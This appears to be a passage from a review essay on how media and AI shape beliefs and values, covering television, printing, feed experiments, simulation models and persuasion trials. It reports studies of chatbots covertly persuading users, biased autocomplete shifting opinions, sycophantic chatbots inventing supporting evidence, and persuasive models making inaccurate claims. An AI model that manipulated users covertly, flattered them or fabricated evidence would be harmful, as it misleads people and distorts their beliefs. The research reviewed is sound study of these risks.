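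Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reran the analysis and reproduced most of the results, but found them fragile. The measure of attitudes to violence combined six questions, three of which showed no response to cable. The strongest response was to a question that interviewers had asked about a wife who took household money for herself, though it was supposed to be about a wife whose family failed to provide expected gifts such as jewellery. Without that question, the effect was smaller and only marginally significant. The effect disappeared when Iversen and Palmer-Jones counted only whether women rejected beating in every situation.

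Cable also had no effect on women with no education, who made up 54% of the panel, whereas in Brazil the least educated responded most. Iversen and Palmer-Jones add that the study was too small to detect modest effects reliably, so some of its positive results may be due to chance. Such large and rapid changes also conflict with earlier Indian research on television serials, including serials made to improve attitudes towards women. The evidence from Brazil is much firmer and shows a modest effect.

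### Printing and the Reformation

Television in these studies altered a few attitudes and choices, but printing may have helped change the religion of much of northern Europe. After Martin Luther published his criticisms of the Church in 1517, reformers spread their case in cheap pamphlets, usually about eight pages long, which people read aloud to those who could not read. Luther's publications sold more than 300,000 copies in three years. Because transport was expensive, printers tended to reprint a work locally instead of shipping copies, so it mattered whether a town had a press.

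But printers settled in large towns with many readers, and such towns might have become Protestant anyway. To address this problem, *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2011) uses distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable, a factor that affects whether a city had a press but should not otherwise affect its religion. Johann Gutenberg invented the European press in Mainz around 1450, and printing spread outwards from there in rough circles. The sample was the cities of central and western Europe with a known population by 1500. Rubin compared them by how likely they were to have a press by 1500, given their distance from Mainz. He controlled for their size, universities, bishops and political status, and for their distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, where the main reformers worked.

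In the 2012 draft of Rubin's *Printing and Protestants*, a printing press made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530, 44 points by 1560 and 29 points by 1600. The published version (2014) gives at least 29 points for 1600. These figures are not comparable with the half a point in Brazil, because a city became Protestant when its council or prince adopted the new faith. One decision could change the official religion of thousands of people, whatever each of them believed. A medium that persuades the few people who make such decisions can affect a society far more than it affects the average person.

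The estimate is valid only if nearness to Mainz did not favour Protestantism in some way that Rubin's controls miss. A more direct test gives weaker support. Among German-speaking cities, 43% of those that printed religious pamphlets before 1530 had converted by that year, against 30% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Cologne, one of the busiest printing centres in Germany, stayed Catholic.

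*Adopting a new religion* (2011) offers a rival explanation. It finds that the pattern of conversions across territories fits the idea that rulers weighed the risks. It was unclear whether the emperor would tolerate Protestantism, and a lord ran less risk if a strong neighbour had already converted. On this account, rulers' caution held the Reformation back, rather than a shortage of preachers or of knowledge about the new faith.

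Evidence on competition between printers suggests that print and politics both mattered. *Media, markets and institutional change* uses data on all known books and pamphlets printed in German-speaking Europe between 1454 and 1600. Cities with more competing printers in 1517 produced more Protestant works. To separate the effect of competition from local demand for Protestant books, the study also uses the deaths of printers, which changed the number of competitors for reasons unrelated to religion. Competition did the most to spread Protestant ideas and change institutions in cities whose governments had the least legal independence from feudal lords.

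Printing also meets the test of breadth better than television does in these studies. *New media and competition* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2019) finds that cities whose printers produced more material for business education also grew more, although the growth may have had other causes. Protestantism persisted after the cities that had presses early lost their advantage. Rubin attributes the declining effect of early presses to politics and to the further spread of printing during the sixteenth century. The new religion no longer depended on pamphlets once a ruler had removed the old clergy and seized the Church's property.

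### Experiments on social media feeds

Ranking algorithms already use machine learning to select what people see. They allow a cleaner test because researchers can randomly assign feeds to users. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta around the 2020 US presidential election. For three months, randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users saw the newest posts first instead of the usual ranked feed. The study included more than 20,000 consenting users on each platform.

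The new feeds contained more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though uncivil language became less common on Facebook. People also spent much less time on the platforms. Yet their views on political issues, their hostility towards the other party and their political knowledge hardly changed. Bagchi and colleagues objected in *Science* in 2024 that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election. The ranked feed in the comparison was therefore not Meta's normal one.

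Later experiments on X did find effects. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of about 1,250 users for ten days during the 2024 campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic practices. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points cooler. Two points is roughly how much these feelings had changed in the United States over three years.

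*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), by Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues, reports a seven-week experiment in 2023 with nearly 5,000 American users. People who switched from a chronological feed to X's ranked feed moved towards conservative positions on policy priorities, the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not move back. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those accounts after leaving the ranked feed. Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

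Length of exposure alone cannot explain these differences, since the longest experiment found the least effect and a ten-day experiment found a clear one. Earlier exposure may matter more. The Meta experiment took people off an algorithm they had used for years, and switching the algorithm off also changed little on X. Finding no effect from switching an algorithm off is therefore weak evidence that switching it on had no effect.

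The results also depend on what the researchers changed. Switching to a chronological feed altered many things at once, and an increase in untrustworthy posts could offset a decrease in uncivil ones. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the hostile posts and then measured hostility, which gave them a better chance of finding an effect. Platforms also rank posts differently, so the rightward shift on X in 2023 does not show what another company's algorithm would do.

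All three experiments treated scattered individuals, whose friends, newspapers and politicians stayed the same, whereas Globo reached whole districts, including people who watched at a neighbour's house. If a ranking algorithm rewards anger, politicians may learn to write angrier posts. Users in both arms of an experiment will see those posts, so comparing the arms cannot reveal the effect. For values that people hold partly because others do, experiments on individuals probably understate the long-run change, although opposing campaigns could also adapt and cancel some of it.

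### From broadcasts and feeds to chatbots

Novelas and pamphlets were one-way media written by people, and feeds mostly pass on what people have posted. A chatbot answers questions on subjects its user chooses. Brazilian viewers, by contrast, saw small families every evening without having asked about family size. Chatbots may therefore have less influence than television on norms that people never think to question, but they may have more influence on decisions people know they face, such as whether to have a third child, because people can ask for advice while they are deciding.

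Chatbots also adapt to the user. Unlike a pamphlet, a chatbot can respond to a reader's doubts, which should strengthen its effect on the individual. Persuasion trials test this effect directly. But adapting to each user may weaken the effect on shared norms. Parents who named a daughter after a heroine could assume that their neighbours had watched the same programme, whereas chatbot users can't assume that others have had the same conversation. Conversations that push users in different directions will also partly cancel out. A common shift is more likely if they all share the same leaning.

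Globo spent an average of about $125,000 per episode on dramas in which Brazilians recognized their own lives. A chatbot can write a story set in the user's own town for almost nothing, which removes one obstacle that foreign programmes faced. But unlike a novela heroine, a chatbot has no family or career for its user to imitate, so it should be a weaker role model.

A few companies supply most chatbots, so the market is closer to Globo's near-monopoly than to the rival print shops of the Reformation. This makes chatbots more likely to influence people uniformly, because one company can change the answers hundreds of millions of people receive. It also makes the influence easier to reverse, at least until people start passing the new views on to one another.

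The historical cases that researchers choose probably exaggerate how much a new medium can be expected to change values. Historians study the Reformation because it succeeded, and media that left values unchanged attract less research. Even good estimates may not apply in other settings, as the contrast between Brazil and India shows.

Researchers also cannot simply repeat the Brazilian study with chatbots, because most countries gained access to them within a short time. They may be able to compare speakers of different languages instead. If a chatbot became fluent in one regional language several years before another, researchers could compare the two groups of speakers, as long as the company had not chosen the first language because its speakers were already changing faster.

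## Mathematical models and simulations of people learning from AI

Nobody has yet lived with chatbots for a generation, so comparing places can't show their long-run effects. Researchers can instead simulate the feedback loop between people and AI for as long as they like. But the results depend almost entirely on the assumptions, and models that differ in one or two of them predict opposite outcomes.

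### The lock-in model

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model a group trying to estimate a single number, such as the temperature of a lake. The group has N members: one AI and N − 1 people. In every round each member takes a reading, which is right on average but contains random error. The people also report their current estimates to the AI, which combines them and announces the result to everyone. The people don't talk to one another.

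Each report consists of an estimate and a degree of confidence. (Statisticians call this precision, and for an honest observer it grows in step with the number of readings.) The AI multiplies each person's confidence by a weight λ1, which stands for how strongly its training makes it learn from users. Each person multiplies the AI's confidence by λ2, which stands for trust. A weight of 0 means ignoring a report and a weight of 1 means taking it at face value. Confidence therefore changes as follows:

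a person's new confidence = own readings + λ2 × the AI's last confidence

the AI's new confidence = own readings + λ1 × the sum of the people's last confidence

Estimates are averaged in the same proportions. The error is treating each incoming report as independent evidence. The AI's announcement partly repeats what people told it a round earlier, so people count their own readings twice. They then report their inflated confidence to the AI, which passes it on again.

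Substituting one equation into the other shows that each round trip from the people to the AI multiplies the people's confidence by (N − 1)·λ1·λ2. If this product is at most 1, everyone's belief converges on the truth. If it is greater than 1, the group is certain to settle on a false value, and no amount of further measurement will correct the error.

With 100 people and one AI, N is 101. If both weights are 0.05, the product is 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25. A reading's echo returns with a quarter of its original weight, then a sixteenth, and so on, so the echoes together add only a third to the weight the reading should have. New readings keep arriving at full weight, and the errors average out.

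If both weights are 0.2, the product is 4, so the echo becomes four times as strong with each round trip. New readings arrive at a steady rate and can never keep pace with this exponential growth. The readings from the first two rounds, including any errors in them, permanently keep about three-quarters of the total weight. After ten round trips, the group's confidence has grown about a million-fold, and almost none of that increase is justified by evidence.

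As printed, the theorem is that the average of a member's own readings does not converge on the truth. This is a notation error, because the average of more and more unbiased readings always converges on the truth. The proof in the appendix is about the member's combined belief, which also includes what they have heard from others, so the theorem should be read as a claim about that belief.

### How much the threshold proves

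"False" in this model means anything other than exactly true. In the example with both weights at 0.2, the locked-in value is typically off by less than a tenth of the error in one person's reading, because it still averages the early readings of a hundred people. The model therefore shows that an error can become permanent, but not whether it is big enough to matter. It would matter if the early reports all erred in the same direction, which the model rules out by assuming independent errors. A chatbot could introduce such a shared bias from the start. *The dynamics of cultural systems* raises the possibility that language models will conserve the norms and biases of their training text and reproduce them worldwide.

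Qiu and colleagues describe the condition for lock-in as fairly weak, since in a group of 101 both weights need only exceed 0.1. If the weights stay fixed as the group grows, the threshold falls, reaching one ten-thousandth for 100 million users. But it is doubtful that they would stay fixed. Suppose the AI's total weight on all its users is capped at 1, so that λ1 = 1/(N − 1). The size of the group then cancels out, the product is λ2, and lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Some people may do that on tax law, but fewer will on how to raise their children. Qiu and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, noting that a poll of five million people may sway a reader less than a conversation with five friends.

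Real systems could lie anywhere between these cases. To find out where, researchers would have to measure how much more firmly a chatbot states a view when more of its users hold it.

The proof also covers trust that changes slowly and differs from person to person, as long as the combined product stays above 1. It doesn't cover people who notice that their thermometers keep contradicting the AI and abruptly stop listening to it. Qiu and colleagues say that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion work against lock-in, but that how these would interact with the loop is an open problem.

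A question of values, such as whether grown children should take in their ageing parents, may have no true answer for a group to get wrong, unlike the temperature of a lake. But opinions can still be double counted. How common a view is among one's neighbours is a matter of fact, and people rely on it when they decide what is normal. Someone who learns from a chatbot that most families now prefer care homes may take this as news about society, when it partly reflects what earlier users typed. The views of whoever happened to use chatbots first could then have a lasting effect on what people think is normal.

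However, the model cannot show that pluralism would shrink, because its members end up agreeing in either case, on the truth below the threshold and on something else above it. The model also treats every disagreement as a measurement error, an assumption that suits thermometer readings better than differences between families.

### One hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues also tried the loop with opinions expressed in words. They had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, play both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The opinions came from four threads on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them, including one about whether a falling population is good for future generations and another about whether US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring after a second cancer diagnosis.

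In each round, the authority saw the agents' beliefs and stated a view, and the agents then revised their beliefs. A larger model scored each belief on a scale from 0 to 1, with an extreme position at each end. On all four topics, the agents converged near 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg, they began in two opposed camps with an average close to 0.5, but after 200 rounds nearly all were at about 0.9. Eight runs showed the same pattern.

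Much of this could come from the instructions. The prompt required agents to state their belief in fewer than ten words, take an "unambiguous stance" and not call the issue complex, so it is unsurprising that few ended up in the middle. It also described the authority as having expertise. Because the same model was used for every role, any bias it had about Ginsburg would shift all 100 agents in the same direction, even if the authority ignored them. A natural control would be an authority that ignores the agents.

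The agents also changed their minds more easily than people usually do. One began with the view that Ginsburg's pride had cost her her legacy, and its prompt gave it only "slightly elevated" trust in the authority. The authority replied, without offering any new fact, that her decision to stay reflected resilience and dedication, and the agent at once concluded that her resilience justified staying. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which language models drifted towards agreement in debates because they accepted and rejected claims unevenly. If language models generally do this, simulations built from them will show convergence whether or not people would converge. Qiu and colleagues' analysis of real chat logs is separate evidence that doesn't depend on simulated people.

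### Conventions among language models

Simulations of this kind are more informative when the agents represent only language models rather than people. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five interactions but no information that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole population had settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

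Some letters were more likely to win than others. Ashery and colleagues studied a version with only two letters, Q and M. Meta's Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time on its first move, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance, so testing one agent at a time would have revealed no bias. By the third move it chose M 56.3% of the time, because it responded differently to histories of success and failure that were identical except that Q and M were swapped. Small differences like this accumulated until the group agreed.

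Ashery and colleagues then planted agents that always used the losing letter. The share needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% of a population of 48 (a single agent) with one model to as much as 67% with another. Comparable laboratory experiments with people suggest a threshold of about 25%. The variation between models is a good reason not to use them as stand-ins for people, and Ashery and colleagues explicitly don't. Their result does suggest that if AI agents come to negotiate and make arrangements with one another on people's behalf, they may develop conventions that nobody chose and that audits of single models would miss. So far the evidence is limited to conventions about letters of the alphabet, which carry no moral weight and didn't affect any people.

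### Cheap answers and rare knowledge

People could also keep an accurate idea of what is typical but forget what is rare. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) represents everything there is to know about a subject as a bell curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. In medicine, influenza would be near the middle and an obscure tropical infection in one of the tails.

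In each round, 25 people choose whether to learn in the traditional way, to learn from an AI at a discount, or not to learn at all. Traditional learning draws from the full distribution of knowledge. The AI draws only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the average, which leaves out more than two-fifths of the distribution. The 100 most recent draws make up public knowledge. People earn more if what they learn brings public knowledge closer to the true distribution, so neglected knowledge becomes more valuable, and some people have a reason to return to traditional learning. Every ten rounds, a new generation takes over and assumes that the knowledge it inherits is the full range.

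Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0, where the two curves are identical, to 1, where they do not overlap. After nine generations the gap was 0.09 when AI cost as much as traditional learning, 0.22 when it was 20% cheaper and 0.40 when it was half the price. Peterson says the gap was 3.2 times larger at half price than at equal cost, but the distances he reports give a ratio of more than four.

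The collapse depends mainly on two assumptions. If the AI covers two standard deviations instead of 0.75, the effect is minimal. Without generational turnover, the tails become thinner but the loss does not get worse over time. How often generations change hardly matters, as long as they do. So collapse requires an AI that leaves out a great deal and later generations who don't know what is missing. The second condition is more plausible, because a doctor who has never heard of a rare infection won't ask a chatbot about it, even if the chatbot could describe it.

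Peterson also suggests that "generations" could mean successive layers of AI use, which would follow one another much faster. For example, people edit encyclopedia entries with AI, an AI writes an article from those entries, and someone reads an AI summary of the article. At each step, the person or AI takes the source to be complete. The whole chain might take a week.

In one model, people can protect public knowledge by seeking out rare knowledge, and they do so more reliably when they learn its value quickly. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) explains why people might stop making the effort. A farmer who works out why her own field floods also learns something about drainage, which benefits her neighbours. If an AI agent tells her where to dig, she has less reason to investigate, and her neighbours learn nothing. General knowledge and knowledge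 of one's own situation are each more valuable when combined with the other. As general knowledge shrinks, people gain less from the effort to learn, and below a critical level, general knowledge and effort decline together. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) warns that society's useful general knowledge could then gradually disappear. It also explains that in this model, moderately accurate AI advice may leave people better off on balance, but very accurate advice can leave them worse off because it removes too much of the incentive to learn.

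*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) accepts that the risk is real but disputes how likely collapse is. The predicted collapse depends on how sharply people reduce their own efforts as AI improves, which the model does not measure. The model also assumes that AI cannot create general knowledge itself, which the critique considers increasingly hard to defend. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* extends Henrich's model to describe how AI could slow progress by narrowing variation, but it similarly lacks strong quantitative validation. It also allows that people who learn with AI might go through the cycle faster and reach a high level of knowledge before progress stalls.

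These models are suggestive at best for norms and customs, because none of them has a term for disagreement about what counts as a loss. A forgotten remedy is a loss to anyone who catches the disease, but people may disagree about whether a forgotten marriage custom is a loss.

### Models that predict polarization or diversity

The AI in the lock-in model pools everyone's reports and gives everyone the same answer. A sycophantic chatbot instead agrees with each user separately. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) finds that this can make people's beliefs diverge.

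In the model, a user wants to know whether vaccines are safe and starts out undecided, at 50%. In each round she says that they are safe or unsafe, with probabilities that match her current beliefs. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and makes something up if necessary. She assumes that the chatbot is impartial and updates her belief by the rules of probability, so each item multiplies the odds of the side it supports by 1.5. Once one side has twelve more items than the other, she is over 99% sure of it.

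Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, almost no simulated users became 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, which is false in the model. With a chatbot that was always sycophantic, half did. Even sycophancy in one reply out of ten raised the rate significantly. All the users started with the same belief, but some became certain of the truth and others of the opposite, depending on which view their first few remarks happened to favor.

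Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. Warning users that the chatbot might be flattering them also only partly helped.

As in the lock-in model, people mistake opinions the AI repeats back to them for independent evidence. If the AI repeats the crowd's opinion, people converge, and if it repeats each user's own opinion, they can diverge. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes much the same mechanism and adds that a population's beliefs may make no progress overall while individual users have quite different experiences. A survey that tracked only the national average could miss these differences. Commercial chatbots repeat both the crowd's opinions and the user's to some extent, since companies train one model on the pooled judgements of many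 people and the model then adapts to each user.

Chandra and colleagues argue that if an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, it should be no surprise that ordinary people are too. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the user in their model hears only from the chatbot, whereas most people also have friends, newspapers and doctors. Real people are also more stubborn than ideal reasoners, which would give them some protection. There is at least one sign of the effect outside the models. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) argues that people usually polarize online by arguing with opponents, but that AI-assisted discussion polarizes them through affirmation, even as their feelings towards the other side soften.

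In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements, such as that parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children. Over seven rounds, each simulated person heard from acquaintances and, in some versions, from a chatbot instructed to agree, disagree or stay neutral. A chatbot that took sides had more influence when it was given the user's profile, including details such as their religion. A neutral chatbot had considerably more influence in groups of similar people than in mixed groups, arguably because like-minded people would otherwise only confirm one another's views. The same chatbot might therefore change opinions more in a close-knit village than in a mixed city. However, language models played all the people, and Grisold and Schneider present their findings as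 hypotheses to test.

A lasting shift may not need a feedback loop. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), an AI rewrites the messages people exchange with a slight, constant bias and never learns from them. The bias still changes where collective opinion settles. Of all these models, this one addresses the direction of change most directly, because the bias determines which way opinion moves. It also implies that whoever sets the bias could change it, which is harder once an AI and its users have absorbed each other's views.

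A single mathematical model can allow opposite outcomes. In *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023), users decide how much to tell an AI about what they want, and explaining takes effort. People who explain little get something close to the average, and later versions of the AI learn from those averages. One of the paper's theorems shows that, from the same starting level of effort, the original diversity can return or everyone can end up producing the same thing, depending on how the level of effort changes afterwards. How alike people's work is at the start is therefore a poor guide to how alike it will become. Much depends on whether later products make it easier to ask for something unusual.

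## Experiments on whether AI changes an individual's values and beliefs

Experiments with real people can measure how much a conversation with an AI changes someone's views, which these simulations had to assume. Researchers randomly assign participants to different chatbots or to a control group, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to the chatbots. Most of these experiments concern opinions about policy, and only a few concern moral judgements. Moral judgements matter more for culture because a single value can support opinions on many subjects.

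### Moral judgements after a five-minute chat

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim about values. The final sample was 53 young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong. They read eight scenarios, including one in which a manager promotes a relative despite her poor work and another in which a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. Participants rated how immoral each act was, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely), then talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. For four scenarios, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating without revealing that aim. For the other four, it chatted about a harmless topic, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight acts once more.

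The direction of the persuasion depended on the first rating. The chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5, and it picked a side at random if the rating was exactly 5. These are the averages for the 26 participants who experienced both directions and returned for the follow-up:

| | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
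| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chat on another subject | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Some of this movement would probably have happened without any persuasion, because of regression to the mean. A rating depends partly on chance, such as the participant's mood or a hasty reading, so the highest ratings tend to be lower the next time and the lowest tend to be higher. The chatbot always pushed ratings in these same directions, high ones down and low ones up. The control average doesn't show this drift because it combines high and low ratings, whose movements cancel out. The problem is worse when people are unsure of their answers, and in a pilot study the average confidence in judgements of these scenarios was only between 3.6 and 5.5 out of 9.

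To check for this, Teng and colleagues split the control scenarios in their supplement by whether participants first rated them above or below 5. Immediately after the chat, ratings had changed significantly only in scenarios where the chatbot had argued about the act. The difference from the matching controls was clear for strictness (p = 0.008, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time) and marginal for leniency (p = 0.045). This is reasonable evidence of an immediate effect.

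The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Over the next two weeks, the control ratings that had started above 5 fell (p = 0.005), as regression to the mean predicts, while the persuaded ratings held steady. Teng and colleagues conclude from the steady ratings that the persuasion persisted, but the fall in the control ratings would have narrowed the gap between the two groups. The natural test would compare the whole change in the persuaded ratings, from first rating to follow-up, with that of controls that started equally high or low, but the supplement doesn't report this comparison.

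Teng and colleagues also claim that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but this seems to rest on a mistake. They report that the effect size (Cohen's d) for their overall index of persuasion rose from 0.181 after the chat to 0.413 at follow-up. For repeated ratings by the same people, d is usually the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, which equals the t statistic divided by the square root of the number of participants. Calculated this way, d fell from 3.514/√51 = 0.49 to 2.081/√45 = 0.31.

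The effect sizes printed for the two directions look like standard deviations. For strictness, the average changes were 1.25 and 1.48 points, and the printed effect sizes are 1.58 and 2.27. Dividing the changes by the printed values gives 0.79 and 0.65, which fit the paper's p-values, unlike the printed values. The same correction for leniency gives 0.54 and 0.51. The corrected effects are still respectable, but they don't grow, and they include any change due to regression to the mean.

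Participants' moral values may not have changed, because they judged one manager and one teacher, and a person can excuse a particular manager without caring any less about fairness. Their views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers shifted slightly at first, but overall the difference from the controls was gone two weeks later. The design also can't separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of spending five minutes thinking about the act, since the control chats were about something else. A neutral chatbot that discussed the teacher and the ruler might also have moved ratings towards the middle.

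### A mixed result on defence spending

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether appeals to values could change a political preference. The researchers recruited 514 American adults and analysed responses from the 336 who completed the study. Participants rated on an eight-point scale whether the United States should spend less or more on defence, before and after talking to one of three chatbots. Two of the chatbots appealed to fiscal responsibility, one to argue for cuts and the other for increases, and the third was neutral.

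Support for spending rose by an average of 0.18 points among people whose chatbot argued for increases, fell by 0.44 among those whose chatbot argued for cuts, and fell by 0.25 among those who talked to the neutral chatbot. The chatbot that argued for increases therefore had a detectable effect compared with a neutral discussion, but the one that argued for cuts did not (p = 0.41). The three groups did not differ in how their views changed on schools, crime prevention or any other area of spending. If the chatbots had altered how much people valued thrift, some of those views would probably have changed too.

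Wise and colleagues present the experiment as a test of value framing alone, but they also instructed both partisan chatbots to persuade. They report a backfire effect, in which people whose values clashed with the chatbot's position moved further away from it, but their evidence for it is weak. Of the 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot that argued for cuts, 12 favoured an increase afterwards, compared with 9 of the 35 who talked to the neutral one. More than a third of the recruits dropped out or failed to complete the required six exchanges, and people who dislike being pushed may have been more likely to leave.

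### Writing with an opinionated assistant

People ask chatbots for help with writing much more often than they ask them to debate politics. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided. The others used an assistant, based on the early large language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant favour one side. Writers could accept its suggestions word by word or ignore them.

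People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in its favour. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Opinions shifted by about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction (d = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one).

Laziness explains only part of this. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences themselves and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. The effect on the posts was largest among people who rushed, but still clear among those who took four to six minutes. Few noticed the slant, and even when the suggestions contradicted their own view, only 30% found them unbalanced.

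Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, published a follow-up in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that it included two experiments with 2,582 participants. In the first, people wrote about standardized tests in education. On a five-point scale, participants who had a biased AI assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had less effect, so the information in the suggestions cannot fully explain the shift. About 30% of participants accepted none of the suggested text, and their opinions shifted too. Perhaps seeing a thought completed in one direction is enough to make that direction come to mind more easily.

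The second experiment recorded people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who used the assistant again moved towards its side, while the control group's didn't change. Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote didn't reduce the shift, and neither did explaining it to others straight afterwards. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that "nothing helped". About three-quarters of the people who used the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Influence that persists despite a warning is hard to describe as ordinary persuasion, though whether it is manipulation also depends on what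 the operator intends.

Both studies used assistants that the researchers had deliberately biased. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the complete sentences that the assistant suggested took the intended side, and an ordinary product is unlikely to be so one-sided on most subjects. The follow-up measured only short-term effects, so the half-point shift may have faded within days. But a post that leans towards the assistant's view stays online for others to read after the writer's opinion has shifted back, so a writing assistant can affect how ideas spread even if it has no lasting effect on its users' own views.

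An AI can also influence people without offering any argument. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of an AI that had learned a bias. They changed their answer in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. But this task tested perception, and people may defer less readily on moral questions, such as whether a teacher should hit a student.

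### Facts persuade better than appeals to values

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand published a trial in which GPT-4 discussed conspiracy theories with people and tailored its arguments to each person. The conversations reduced belief in the theories, and the reduction was still present two months later. Later research has found that AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. AI can move people toward or away from the truth, depending on what its operators tell it to argue.

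The largest investigation of what makes chatbots persuasive is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, for about nine minutes on average. The model was instructed to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100, and the different versions of the AI raised agreement by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

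The researchers compared eight persuasion strategies. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, raising agreement by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's existing values, did worse than the plain instruction, as did deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and personal stories. Across the strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

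These results suggest that the chatbots mostly changed people's factual beliefs rather than their values. Someone who hears ten new claims about the cost of prisons may come to favour shorter sentences without thinking punishment any less important. If so, AI may have less influence on customs that don't depend much on facts, such as grown children taking in their ageing parents. This is only an inference, since the experiments measured opinions on policy and not the values behind them.

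Personal information about users made the AI only slightly more persuasive. Giving it a participant's initial opinion and reasons, or training it on details such as age and party, added 0.43 points on average and never more than one. In Grisold and Schneider's discussions, a chatbot swayed simulated people more easily when it had their profiles, so simulations may exaggerate the value of personal data. If the same facts persuade nearly everyone, opinions are more likely to shift in the same direction.

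A company can make its chatbot more persuasive without intending to. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released nearly eight months apart and thought to be equal in size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. That is more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in the computing power used to train a model. Small organizations can also build persuasive systems. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of several replies would change someone's mind most, and used it to choose the replies of a small open model that can run on a laptop. The small model was then at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

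More persuasive AI tended to make less accurate claims. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate according to human-validated ratings, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors seem to have been a side effect of its persuasiveness, not the cause, because explicitly telling another model to make things up did not make that model more persuasive.

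### AI against debaters and canvassers

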